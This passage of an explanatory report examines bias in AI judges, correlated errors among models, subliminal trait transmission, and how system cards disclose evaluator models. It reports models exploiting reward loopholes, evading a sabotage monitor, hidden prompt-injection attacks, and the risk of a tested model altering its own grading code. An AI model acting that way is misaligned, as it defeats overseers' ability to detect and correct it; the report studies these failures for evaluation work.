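Three judges favoured their own company's models, but Haiku did the reverse, although it comes from the same company as Opus and Sonnet. GPT-6 Luna's strongest preference was for Anthropic's models, which it favoured 24.5 points more than the voters did. A judge's family is therefore not enough to predict the size or even the direction of its bias. The human votes are an imperfect standard, since the voters were ordinary users who may have rewarded presentation over accuracy.

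Arena (2026), the company that collects these votes, found in a separate analysis that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Other studies found smaller effects. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found only a slight preference for stories from the judge's own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma judges favoured their smaller relatives by 3.8 points and Llama judges favoured theirs by 2.6.

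The result closest to a safety evaluation comes from *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. *CAREBench* analysed 7,489 verdicts, adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's overall quality, and found that judges were less likely to mark a response unacceptable when it came from their own family. The effect was modest, but dangerous because it could let unacceptable responses pass.

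### Comparing the remedies

Li and colleagues tested several remedies on pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 was the judge, and one answer in each pair came from a related student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured

error bias = share of the student's true losses that the judge calls wins − share of its true wins that the judge calls losses

For example, a judge that wrongly accepts the student in 30% of the student's losses and wrongly rejects it in 12% of the student's wins has an error bias of 18 points. An error bias of zero means that the two error rates are equal, but they could both be high.

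| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warn the judge against bias | 18.3 |
| Have the judge reason before its verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase the text | 18.7 |
| Apply one overall correction | 20.7 |
| Apply a correction based on similar human-labelled examples | 7.3 |

Only the last method, contextual calibration, helped much. It estimates the judge's bias on labelled examples similar to the case being judged and adjusts the verdict to compensate. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary. They also report no results from an unrelated judge on the same pairs, so part of the 17.8 may come from a preference for the students' style that any judge would have.

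Calibration needs human labels on the same kind of question the judge will grade. If Heron's evaluators calibrated Osprey 2 on common painkillers, the correction might not work for rare drug interactions. Correcting the average can also leave individual mistakes in place. If Osprey 2 wrongly passes one dangerous answer and wrongly fails one safe answer, the two mistakes cancel out in the average, but the dangerous answer is still approved.

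Rewriting reduced the disagreement between judges in the style experiment, but paraphrasing did not bring GPT-4 any closer to human verdicts. Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, found that disguising authorship can make judges more accurate, but that some kinds of rewriting do not help. In a safety test, the rewriting model might add a warning that the original answer lacked. A rewriting model from the judge's family could also give every answer the style that the judge prefers.

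Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces a judge's self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it substantially reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects after controlling for question difficulty, and Qwen judges became more biased. Having judges score one aspect of an answer at a time may be more promising. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that this reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. For Heron, a judge could check separately whether the answer names the dangerous interaction.

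Swapping the judge removes a known relation and is the first thing to try. Developers can plan for this by using one judge during training and another for the final evaluation, as in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026). The paper acknowledges that this separation does not extend to the judges' pre-training data. A new judge may also be worse. GPT-6 Luna had no significant preference for OpenAI's models, but only seven of its 14 firm conclusions in Han and Kim's main comparison matched the human result. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched it on 22 of 23, and both were wrong about the same pair of models.

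A mixed panel reduces a judge's bias but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges overrates Heron by six points, the panel's average overrates it by two. The reduction depends on who else is on the panel, and Awuni and colleagues found that giving more weight to one candidate's family changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. A larger panel isn't necessarily better either, since the majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges matched the human ranking less closely than the best single judge did.

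Heron's evaluators should therefore replace Osprey 2 with judges that have no known link to either Osprey, and spend what they can on pharmacists' labels. Even a few hundred labelled answers would let them choose the judge that agrees best with pharmacists, and they could then use a separate set of labels to measure the remaining bias.

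## Measuring the errors that related models share

Heron's evaluators have replaced Osprey 2 with judges that have no known link to either Osprey model. The new judges may still approve Heron's advice about the herbal remedy if their training data contained the same error. The evaluators need to measure how often the judges err on the same answers to find out how much protection a second or third judge adds.

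### Why agreement overstates reliability

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of Heron's dangerous answers. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the misses are correlated, the rate is higher:

joint miss rate = q² + ρq(1 − q)

Here q is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both checkers always miss the same answers. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, both checkers miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of dangerous answers. Out of 1,000 dangerous answers, 55 get past both checkers, compared with 10 if their misses were independent. The second checker misses 55% of the answers that the first one misses.

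For a larger panel, a standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces noise when their errors are independent, but correlation can remove most of that gain. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent judges. As the panel grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The limit here is 1.67, so even a hundred such judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

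The formula describes how noisy the panel's average is. It does not give the chance that all five judges pass the same dangerous answer. That chance also depends on how the errors cluster, so evaluators who need it have to estimate it directly by counting those cases.

### Counting joint errors

The evaluators need items whose correct verdict they already know. In this invented example, pharmacists have identified 1,000 of Heron's answers as unsafe and sorted them by how hard the danger is to spot. Two judges then grade all 1,000 answers.

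| Unsafe answers | Number | Missed by each judge | Both would miss if independent | Both actually miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot | 800 | 20 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Hard to spot | 200 | 80 | 32 | 47 |
| All, ignoring difficulty | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 55 |

The judges share 45 more misses than chance predicts when difficulty is ignored, but any two judges tend to miss the hard answers. Calculating the expected number of shared misses within each difficulty group and adding the results gives 32.5, so difficulty explains half of the excess. The other 22.5 shared misses need another explanation, such as common training data. The eight shared misses among the easy answers are the most suspicious, because chance predicts at most one.

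For a safety claim, the relevant figure is 55, because a dangerous answer that both judges miss can harm a patient whatever the reason they missed it. The adjusted figure is useful for deciding what to do next. If difficulty explains most of the shared misses, another unrelated judge will probably miss the same answers, so pharmacists should review the hard cases themselves. If difficulty explains few of them, a judge with a different lineage may help.

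With 100 unsafe answers, the evaluators would expect one joint miss if the judges were independent and five or six if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Those counts are too close to distinguish reliably, so the evaluators would need a larger sample.

In multiple-choice tests, recording which wrong answer each model gave also helps, since two models can fail for different reasons. The investigator should rotate the options, because a preference for a particular letter can look like a shared misconception. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that letter preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, though most of it came from one small Llama model.

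### How alike models' errors are

Kim and colleagues compared models on two public leaderboards, counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 33% | 12.7% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 60% | 42.3% |
| Extra agreement if the models share a company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
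| Extra agreement if they share an architecture | not available | 7.6 points |

Being related explains only a small part of why models make the same errors. On HELM, when two models from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement rising by about 5.5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Comparing agreement with the random baseline overstates the evidence for shared errors, because the baseline assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen.

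Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a more refined measure. It builds on an older one, called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement means both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed agreement of 82% gives an error consistency of 0, and 91% gives 0.5. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model was. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, fixes both problems by using the probability each model assigns to every option. A CAPA score of 0 still means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would.

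One experiment used CAPA to test nine judges on 39 models. Each model answered 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard academic benchmark, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers were used to calculate similarity scores and true accuracy, while the judges marked the free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

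All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. The study cannot show that similarity caused the higher scores, and shared stylistic preferences could contribute. But it suggests that evaluators should check how much a judge's errors overlap with the tested model's, even if the two models come from different companies.

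Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with models from other developers that had about the same accuracy. The mistakes of more capable models were more alike. If this trend continues, it will be hardest to find an independent judge for the strongest models, whose mistakes people are also least able to spot.

### Two indices of dependence

Goel and colleagues measured similarity on the same questions that the judges graded. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues ran a stricter test in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (first released in April 2026), measuring dependence on one set of questions and judge bias on another. The framework's two indices both adjust for features of each question.

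The Behavioral Entanglement Index (BEI) measures whether two models fail together more often than difficulty would predict. For each question, d is the share of the other models that got it wrong. The investigator estimates how likely each model in the pair is to fail at that difficulty, then averages this quantity over all questions:

(1 − d) × (1 if both failed, otherwise 0, minus the product of their failure probabilities)

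The first factor gives more weight to easy questions. Suppose 10% of the other models fail a question and each model in the pair has a 5% chance of failing. If both fail, the question contributes about 0.90. If 90% of the others fail, each model in the pair has a 90% chance of failing, and both fail, the question contributes only 0.02.

The Cumulative Information Gain (CIG) measures whether two models choose the same wrong option more often than expected. Its baseline comes from the wrong options that other models chose, which solves the problem of tempting options in Kim and colleagues' comparison. A shared wrong choice counts more when the other models' wrong choices are spread over many options than when nearly all of those models chose the same one.

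Kuai and colleagues calculated both indices for 18 models from six families, using 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions on biology and psychology. They then had GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B judge answers to 1,000 questions on law and business, and to MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark without multiple-choice options. To measure how far a judge endorsed a model's wrong answers, they used its precision, which is the share of the answers it accepts that are actually right:

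over-endorsement = the judge's overall precision − its precision for that model

| Measure of dependence | Correlation with over-endorsement, MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| BEI | 0.508 | 0.441 |
| CIG | 0.520 | 0.457 |
| Ordinary correlation of errors | 0.063 | 0.187 |

Both indices predicted over-endorsement on new subjects and, less strongly, on a different type of test. The ordinary correlation was not a significant predictor in either case.

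These correlations could be too high because they do not control for the tested model's accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote them. Its precision is 92% for a model that is right 80% of the time, but only 75% for a model that is right half the time. The weaker model looks over-endorsed even though the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates for both. Weak models also make more errors that could be shared, which can raise their dependence scores.

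The BEI result also depends on how much extra weight the index gives easy questions. Removing this weighting lowers the MATH-500 correlation from 0.441 to 0.032, while squaring the weight lowers it to 0.275, which is not significant.

BEI was high within the Llama family, but Kuai and colleagues also found significant dependence among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, which are not known to be related. They conclude that dependence extends beyond genealogy but do not claim to know the cause. Undisclosed distillation, similar web data or similar training methods could each produce this pattern. High dependence between two apparently unrelated models is therefore a reason to test for a hidden teacher, but it is not evidence that one exists.

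Kuai and colleagues also used the indices to give less weight to judges that depend on the tested model or on one another. A simple majority vote of the three judges was 84.7% accurate. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1%. Adding the dependence scores raised it only to 88.2%, so the indices are more useful for detecting dependence than for correcting for it.

### How many votes a panel is worth

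In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for effective judges to nine models from seven families, using four tasks of 1,000 items each. In three of the tasks, the models judged how sentences relate to one another, and 100 people had labelled every item. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models judged which of two answers was better.

| Task | Mean correlation of errors | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
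|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. When all nine actual judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every task, but finding that judge required an answer key.

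Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation on MNLI to 0.456. Choosing judges from different families did not help much either. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93.

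Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping. The mean correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, making the whole panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed every individual judge, so a correlated panel can still be useful, even though its size is a poor guide to its reliability.

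Without an answer key, evaluators can look for judges that produce text in different ways. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how well each pair's answers compressed together as files, after removing the effects of length and character frequency. Answers that compress better together share more structure.

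Pairs that shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten separate benchmarks, though the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. Panels of five models chosen for their diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. The method could help narrow a list of judges for Heron, but the evaluators would still need pharmacists' labels to know how many dangerous answers the chosen judges miss.

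### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Capable models may make similar errors because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, whose paper Garg also co-wrote. They fitted a statistical model from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

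Adjusting for difficulty can hide the dependence that the investigator is looking for, because the difficulty estimates came from the models' own failures. If most models have learned the same false belief, a question about it will look hard, and the adjustment will attribute their shared error to the question's difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models. When they analysed those models alone, the correlation between them almost vanished, but it reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming that the models share errors.

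Difficulty alone could not explain the pattern of errors on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which includes many open models. The models formed two clusters that matched their developers and families better than they matched any academic subject, so lineage probably contributes to shared errors. HELM's models were too alike to test this. Jo and colleagues recommend using a diverse set of models and checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable baselines.

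It is better to measure difficulty with people, as Kohli did. Kohli also estimated how independent people are by drawing ten of the 100 human labels for each item. These labels are independent for any given item, so any correlation between people's errors must come from ambiguous items. Ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.17. The models' correlations on the same tasks were 0.33 to 0.39. On this estimate, ambiguity accounts for between a fifth and a half of the models' shared errors. The estimate leaves out items that are clear to people but hard for models.

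Mistakes in the answer key can also make models appear to share errors. If 3% of the key is wrong, two flawless models will both be marked wrong on those items for giving identical answers, and their errors will appear perfectly correlated. This could contribute to the trend that Goel and colleagues found, because mistakes in the key make up a larger share of models' apparent errors as the models improve. They checked whether difficulty explained the trend and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, but this does not rule out mislabelled questions as a cause.

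In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors correlated at about 0.65 by the more robust measures. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong. Removing those items changed the models' average error by only 5.3%, so a faulty key was not the main cause. A faulty key could account for a larger share of the measured error in stronger models, which make fewer real mistakes.

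Evaluators can check this with little effort by having experts review every item on which most models gave the same "wrong" answer. For Heron, pharmacists might find that the models were right about some drug pairs and the reference table was out of date.

Question difficulty and incorrect answer keys can therefore explain part of the correlation, but not all of it. Shared errors are also weak evidence that models are related, since models from different companies share many errors too.

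### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The herbal error reached Heron through explicit statements in some of Osprey 1's answers that the combination was safe. A student model can also acquire a teacher's trait from data that does not mention the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) is the latest version of the main study and appeared in *Nature* on 15 April 2026.

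In their best-known experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that was not a properly formatted list and kept 10,000 examples. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these examples and asked for its favourite animal. It chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. A copy trained on numbers from a model without the owl instruction showed no comparable change.

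Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make models give malicious answers on other subjects. This teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the lists gave harmful or malicious answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

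The effect also appeared with more realistic data. The malicious teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed every solution with a wrong answer or any sign of malice, which was 56% of them. A student trained on the rest still gave malicious answers about 8% of the time.

Transmission depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably pass traits to each other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did, and an OpenAI developer has said the two share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

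Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a teacher and student start with identical weights, and one small training step gives the teacher a trait. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any subject, its weights cannot move against the teacher's change, and will almost always move partly in the same direction. The student therefore acquires some of the trait. The proof covers only small steps and does not predict how strong the effect will be after ordinary training.

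Subliminal learning therefore cannot easily explain the correlations between Claude, Gemini and GPT judges, which presumably have different starting points. Subliminal learning matters more within a family, where developers often train a new model on outputs from an earlier version or a sibling.

### Replications and a sceptical result

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Gemma 3 4B. They could not repeat the main experiments because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 models. Politicians transmitted more strongly than animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved Donald Trump, a Qwen student mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, up from 0.06% for a control. Chess moves also carried preferences,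 though less strongly than numbers.

The effect was far from universal. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers generated by teachers that favored those animals.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments with open models, transmission was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it received the same system message as in training, but in 12.9% without a system message, close to the original model's 8.9%.

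These results make subliminal learning look more fragile than the early experiments suggested. But the evidence cannot fully support the paper's title, because the malicious students came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service works. Even an effect limited to LoRA would matter in practice, since many developers use it.

### What this means for filtering synthetic data

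A developer cannot rely on a content filter to remove such traits. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiment, a simple classifier scored only 0.53 at distinguishing a panda-loving teacher's numbers from a control's, where guessing gives 0.50. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced teachers' sequences with artificial ones made by resampling numbers, and 40% to 92% of the transmission remained. The signal seems to lie partly in the overall pattern of the data, so deleting suspicious examples one at a time may leave most of it intact.

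The simplest precaution is to choose a teacher that started from a different base model. The drawback is that the student may gain less from the teacher's text. Alemohammad and colleagues found that a small Qwen model gained most from text that it or a close relative had written. The precaution can also fail. In experiments with small image classifiers, Cloud and colleagues found that traits could pass between models with different starting points if one had first learned to behave like the other.

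If the teacher and student must share a base model, the developer should test the teacher for unwanted traits before generating any data. The developer should also train a second student on the same prompts with answers from the unmodified base model, then compare the two students on questions unrelated to the training task. Nief and colleagues' results suggest running this comparison with both the system message used in training and the one users will have, because a test with the wrong message could miss the trait.

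Better filters may be possible. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight new fine-tuning tasks and describes a method that identified and prevented it without making the student model worse at the task. The experiments used animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, so the method still needs testing on harmful traits and larger models.

The starting weights recorded in a lineage graph show where the risk of subliminal learning is highest. Heron and Osprey 1 have different base models, so a hidden trait is less likely to have passed between them than an ordinary factual error. The developer can look for factual errors by checking Osprey 1's answers against a reliable drug reference. The risk of subliminal learning would be greater if the company built Heron 2 from Heron's base model and trained it on Heron's answers. Checking those answers for medical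 accuracy would still be worthwhile, but the company would also need to test Heron 2's behaviour on subjects the answers never mention.

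## How developers disclose the models used in safety evaluations

Heron's evaluators know which models wrote their questions and graded the answers because they chose those models. Someone reading a safety claim about another company's model has to learn this from the developer. The main source is usually the system card, a long report on how the developer tested a new model for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

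### How an automated safety evaluation works

An automated safety evaluation usually starts from a scenario, a short description of a situation in which a model might misbehave. An investigator model acts out the scenario by writing the user's messages. If the tested model can use tools such as email, the investigator may also invent the tools' results. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the tested model's behaviour. Models can write the scenarios too. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a large collection of tests written by language models.

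For Heron, a scenario might describe a patient who takes a heart drug and wants a herbal remedy, but mentions the drug only if asked. Osprey 2 could play the patient, and a judge would score whether Heron asked about other medicines and gave safe advice.

Using models related to the tested model can weaken each step of the evaluation. Osprey 2 treats the remedy as safe to take with the heart drug, so it would be unlikely to write this scenario. If it played the patient, it might accept a vague answer that a real patient would question, and the conversation could end before Heron made its mistake. If it were the judge, it would give Heron's mistaken answer a passing grade.

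A less obvious way for a model to affect an evaluation is through the evaluation code. Suppose Heron's longest answers crash the grading program, and a coding assistant repairs it by skipping any answer that causes an error. The longest answers tend to be about patients who take several drugs, so the evaluation loses its hardest cases. Any assistant could make this mistake. Using the tested model itself as the assistant adds a further risk, because a model that misbehaves on purpose could alter the test meant to catch it. A person should review every change to the code that selects, runs or scores test cases, and rescoring some saved transcripts after each change would show whether it affected the results.

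### Claude models in the audit of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) names the models in most of these roles. Fable and Mythos have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. The broadest test of their behaviour is an automated audit with about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations of each tested model.

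The investigators were the tested model's predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, and a "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards. They could play the user, invent tool results, and rewind a conversation to try something else. Mythos 5 also judged every transcript, scoring it on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The table compares this audit with some other tests in the card.

| Test | Source of the scenarios or attacks | Simulated user | Judge | Human check |
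|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | Mostly people | Mythos 5 and its helpful-only variant | Mythos 5 | Experts read hundreds of transcripts across the whole alignment assessment |
| Long conversations about harmful requests | Anthropic's policy experts | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not named in the test's description | Policy experts reviewed transcripts |
| Cheating during training | The training tasks | None | Claude Opus 4.8 | Not stated |
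| Hidden instructions on web pages | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | None | A program | People reviewed the successful attacks |

People wrote most of the audit's scenarios, which limits bias from the test writer, but the judge, Mythos 5, is closely related to the model being tested. Anthropic does not report how often Mythos 5's audit scores agree with human scores, or any results from another company's judge. Experts who read the transcripts can catch obvious errors, but without an agreement rate, readers cannot tell how many bad transcripts Mythos 5 passed.

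Anthropic describes the judge in a test of political even-handedness only as "a Claude grader". Disclosing the exact version would be useful, because Han and Kim's Claude judges were not all biased in the same direction.

Anthropic says the tested model's training data included "synthetic data generated by other models" but does not name those models. Mythos 5, the audit's judge, could have been one of them. Li and colleagues measured the most preference leakage when the judge had also generated training data for the tested model. Readers can establish that Mythos 5 and the tested model belong to the same family, but not whether they have this closer link.

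Anthropic addresses contamination by stating that, apart from marked exceptions, none of its alignment evaluations use the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs as training. This commitment is useful and more specific than a general assurance that the test was new to the model. It covers the test material but not habits or errors that the judge and the tested model may share.

### Why a developer might use its own models

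Scoring 4,100 investigations on several dozen dimensions takes more than 100,000 judgements per tested model, far more than experts could make before a release, so using a model as the judge is practical. Anthropic also seeds some investigations with copies of its internal code and real staff sessions, which it may not want to send to a competitor. The investigator also has to play criminals and manipulators convincingly. Another company's public model might refuse these roles, while Anthropic can use a helpful-only variant of its own model.

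These reasons plausibly justify using an in-house investigator, but they do less to justify relying on a single in-house judge. Many of the transcripts contain nothing confidential, and a judge only has to read harmful requests, not write them. Anthropic could rescore a few hundred of these transcripts with two other companies' models and ask people to settle the disagreements.

Anthropic says the audit scores are mainly useful for comparing models. If Mythos 5 is equally lenient towards every Claude model, that leniency does not distort a comparison between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, but it would make bad behaviour look rarer than it is. If every Claude model shared a dangerous behaviour that Mythos 5 did not recognise, none of the scores would reflect it.

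Mythos 5 gave itself a worse overall score for misaligned behaviour than it gave Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5. This is mildly reassuring because any bias in its own favour was too small to put it first, although an independent judge might have scored it even worse.

An older judge can also miss what a newer model can do. Anthropic had used earlier models to check its computer-use training environments for loopholes, such as ways to earn a reward without doing the task, but those models were not capable enough to find some of the loopholes that Mythos 5.1 later exploited. When Anthropic audited every environment, it found that around half rewarded such behaviour or left an opening for it. Some environments had never gone through the improved checks, so the older models' limits explain only part of the failure.

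### Testing a judge with false labels

In one test of whether a Claude judge favours Claude, Anthropic has the judge grade transcripts that show unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading the user or taking unauthorised actions. The judge grades each transcript twice, once when told that Claude wrote it and once when told that another leading model did. The difference between the scores is the bias, since the transcript is the same both times.

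Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that the author was Claude. It is the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias on this test, so Mythos 5, the judge in the audit, did not show one. This bias will matter more if Anthropic uses Mythos 5.1 to judge a later model. A bias of 0.1 points is small, but it could change the ranking of two models with nearly equal scores if only one is a Claude model.

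The test measures only the effect of the label, so finding no effect is evidence against deliberate or conscious favouritism but not against preference leakage. A Claude judge could favour Claude's style without recognising it, as Li and colleagues' judges seemed to do with their student models. If it did so equally under both labels, the difference between its scores would be zero. To detect this bias, Anthropic would need unlabelled transcripts from Claude and from other companies' models, matched by people for how bad the behaviour is.

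### When a related judge is the right choice

In some tests the judge is part of the safety system under study. Anthropic used LinuxArena, which Redwood Research and EquiStamp developed, to see whether a model can sabotage a computer system undetected. The tested model does an ordinary software task and a harmful side task, such as weakening a firewall. A monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the whole transcript and scores how suspicious it is. Mythos 5.1, given instructions optimised to help it avoid detection, completed the side task unnoticed in about 13% of attempts with extended reasoning and 22% without it.

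Replacing Opus 4.8 with an unrelated monitor would make this test less informative for Anthropic. The test uses the same monitor prompt that Anthropic uses on its internal traffic. If Anthropic's internal monitor is also Opus 4.8, the 13% and 22% already reflect any blind spots that the two models share, which Anthropic needs to know about. The figures would not apply to a customer who used a different monitor.

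### Which model gave the answer

A system card also has to make clear which model produced the tested answers. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. This rerouting had a large effect on Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models, then ran it on Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later repeated the test with a stronger attacker. Both tests were run without Anthropic's additional protection against prompt injection.

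| Attacker | Requests passed to Opus 4.8 | Attempts that succeeded | Successes on requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 9.26% | 0 of 369 |
| Stronger | About 64% | 56.87% | 0 of 2,826 |

The rows in Anthropic's tables are labeled "Fable 5.1", but every successful attack by the stronger attacker was on Opus 4.8. The overall rates describe the product a customer would use, and Anthropic explains the difference in the text. Someone who copied only the overall rate into a model comparison would attribute Opus 4.8's weakness to Fable 5.1. The lack of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 does not show that it is immune, because the classifiers decided which requests it answered and may have diverted the most aggressive attacks.

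Results also depend on which models the attacks were developed against. Gray Swan has a separate benchmark of 1,804 attacks that people submitted in public competitions. Many of these attacks exploit the particular models that contestants targeted, so those models usually do worse on the benchmark, which is the reverse of test-writer bias. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets.

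### A model's review of its successor's safety report

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review a near-final draft of the alignment section. Mythos 5 could read many internal Slack channels and direct other agents to check particular points. It called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary" but noted that the draft described one incident from outside testing in detail while covering two related observations only in aggregate. It also noted that the draft left out a borderline audit result and some known gaps in the audit's scenarios.

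Anthropic published the review, the main prompt and a reply. It said that it needed third parties' approval to describe the two observations, that the audit result was within the noise, and that no feasible number of investigations could characterise the rarest behaviours well.

The review is a useful check on whether the published text matches the internal record, and it did find omissions. It is a much weaker check on the audit itself, because Mythos 5 had served as both an investigator and the judge. If Mythos 5 failed to recognise a dangerous behaviour when scoring the transcripts, it would probably not notice that the behaviour was missing from the report. Anthropic's description of the review as an experimental source of additional assurance seems about right.

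Errors in the audit can also affect larger safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Mythos 5, uses the alignment assessment as one of four arguments that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The report also contains a review by Claude. A reader should trace such an argument back to the judge and not count the audit and Claude's review as independent evidence.

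In the prompt for Mythos 5's review, Anthropic gives its general reasons for withholding information, which are to avoid disclosing competitively sensitive details, drawing attention to ways of misusing the model, or publishing claims it cannot substantiate. Anthropic does not link any of these reasons to the unnamed generators. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists the training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

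The most likely reason Anthropic doesn't disclose the full list of generators is that it could help rivals copy the training process. But Anthropic could give evaluators most of the information they need by disclosing whether the judge was one of the generators, without naming the others.

### The 5.2 models

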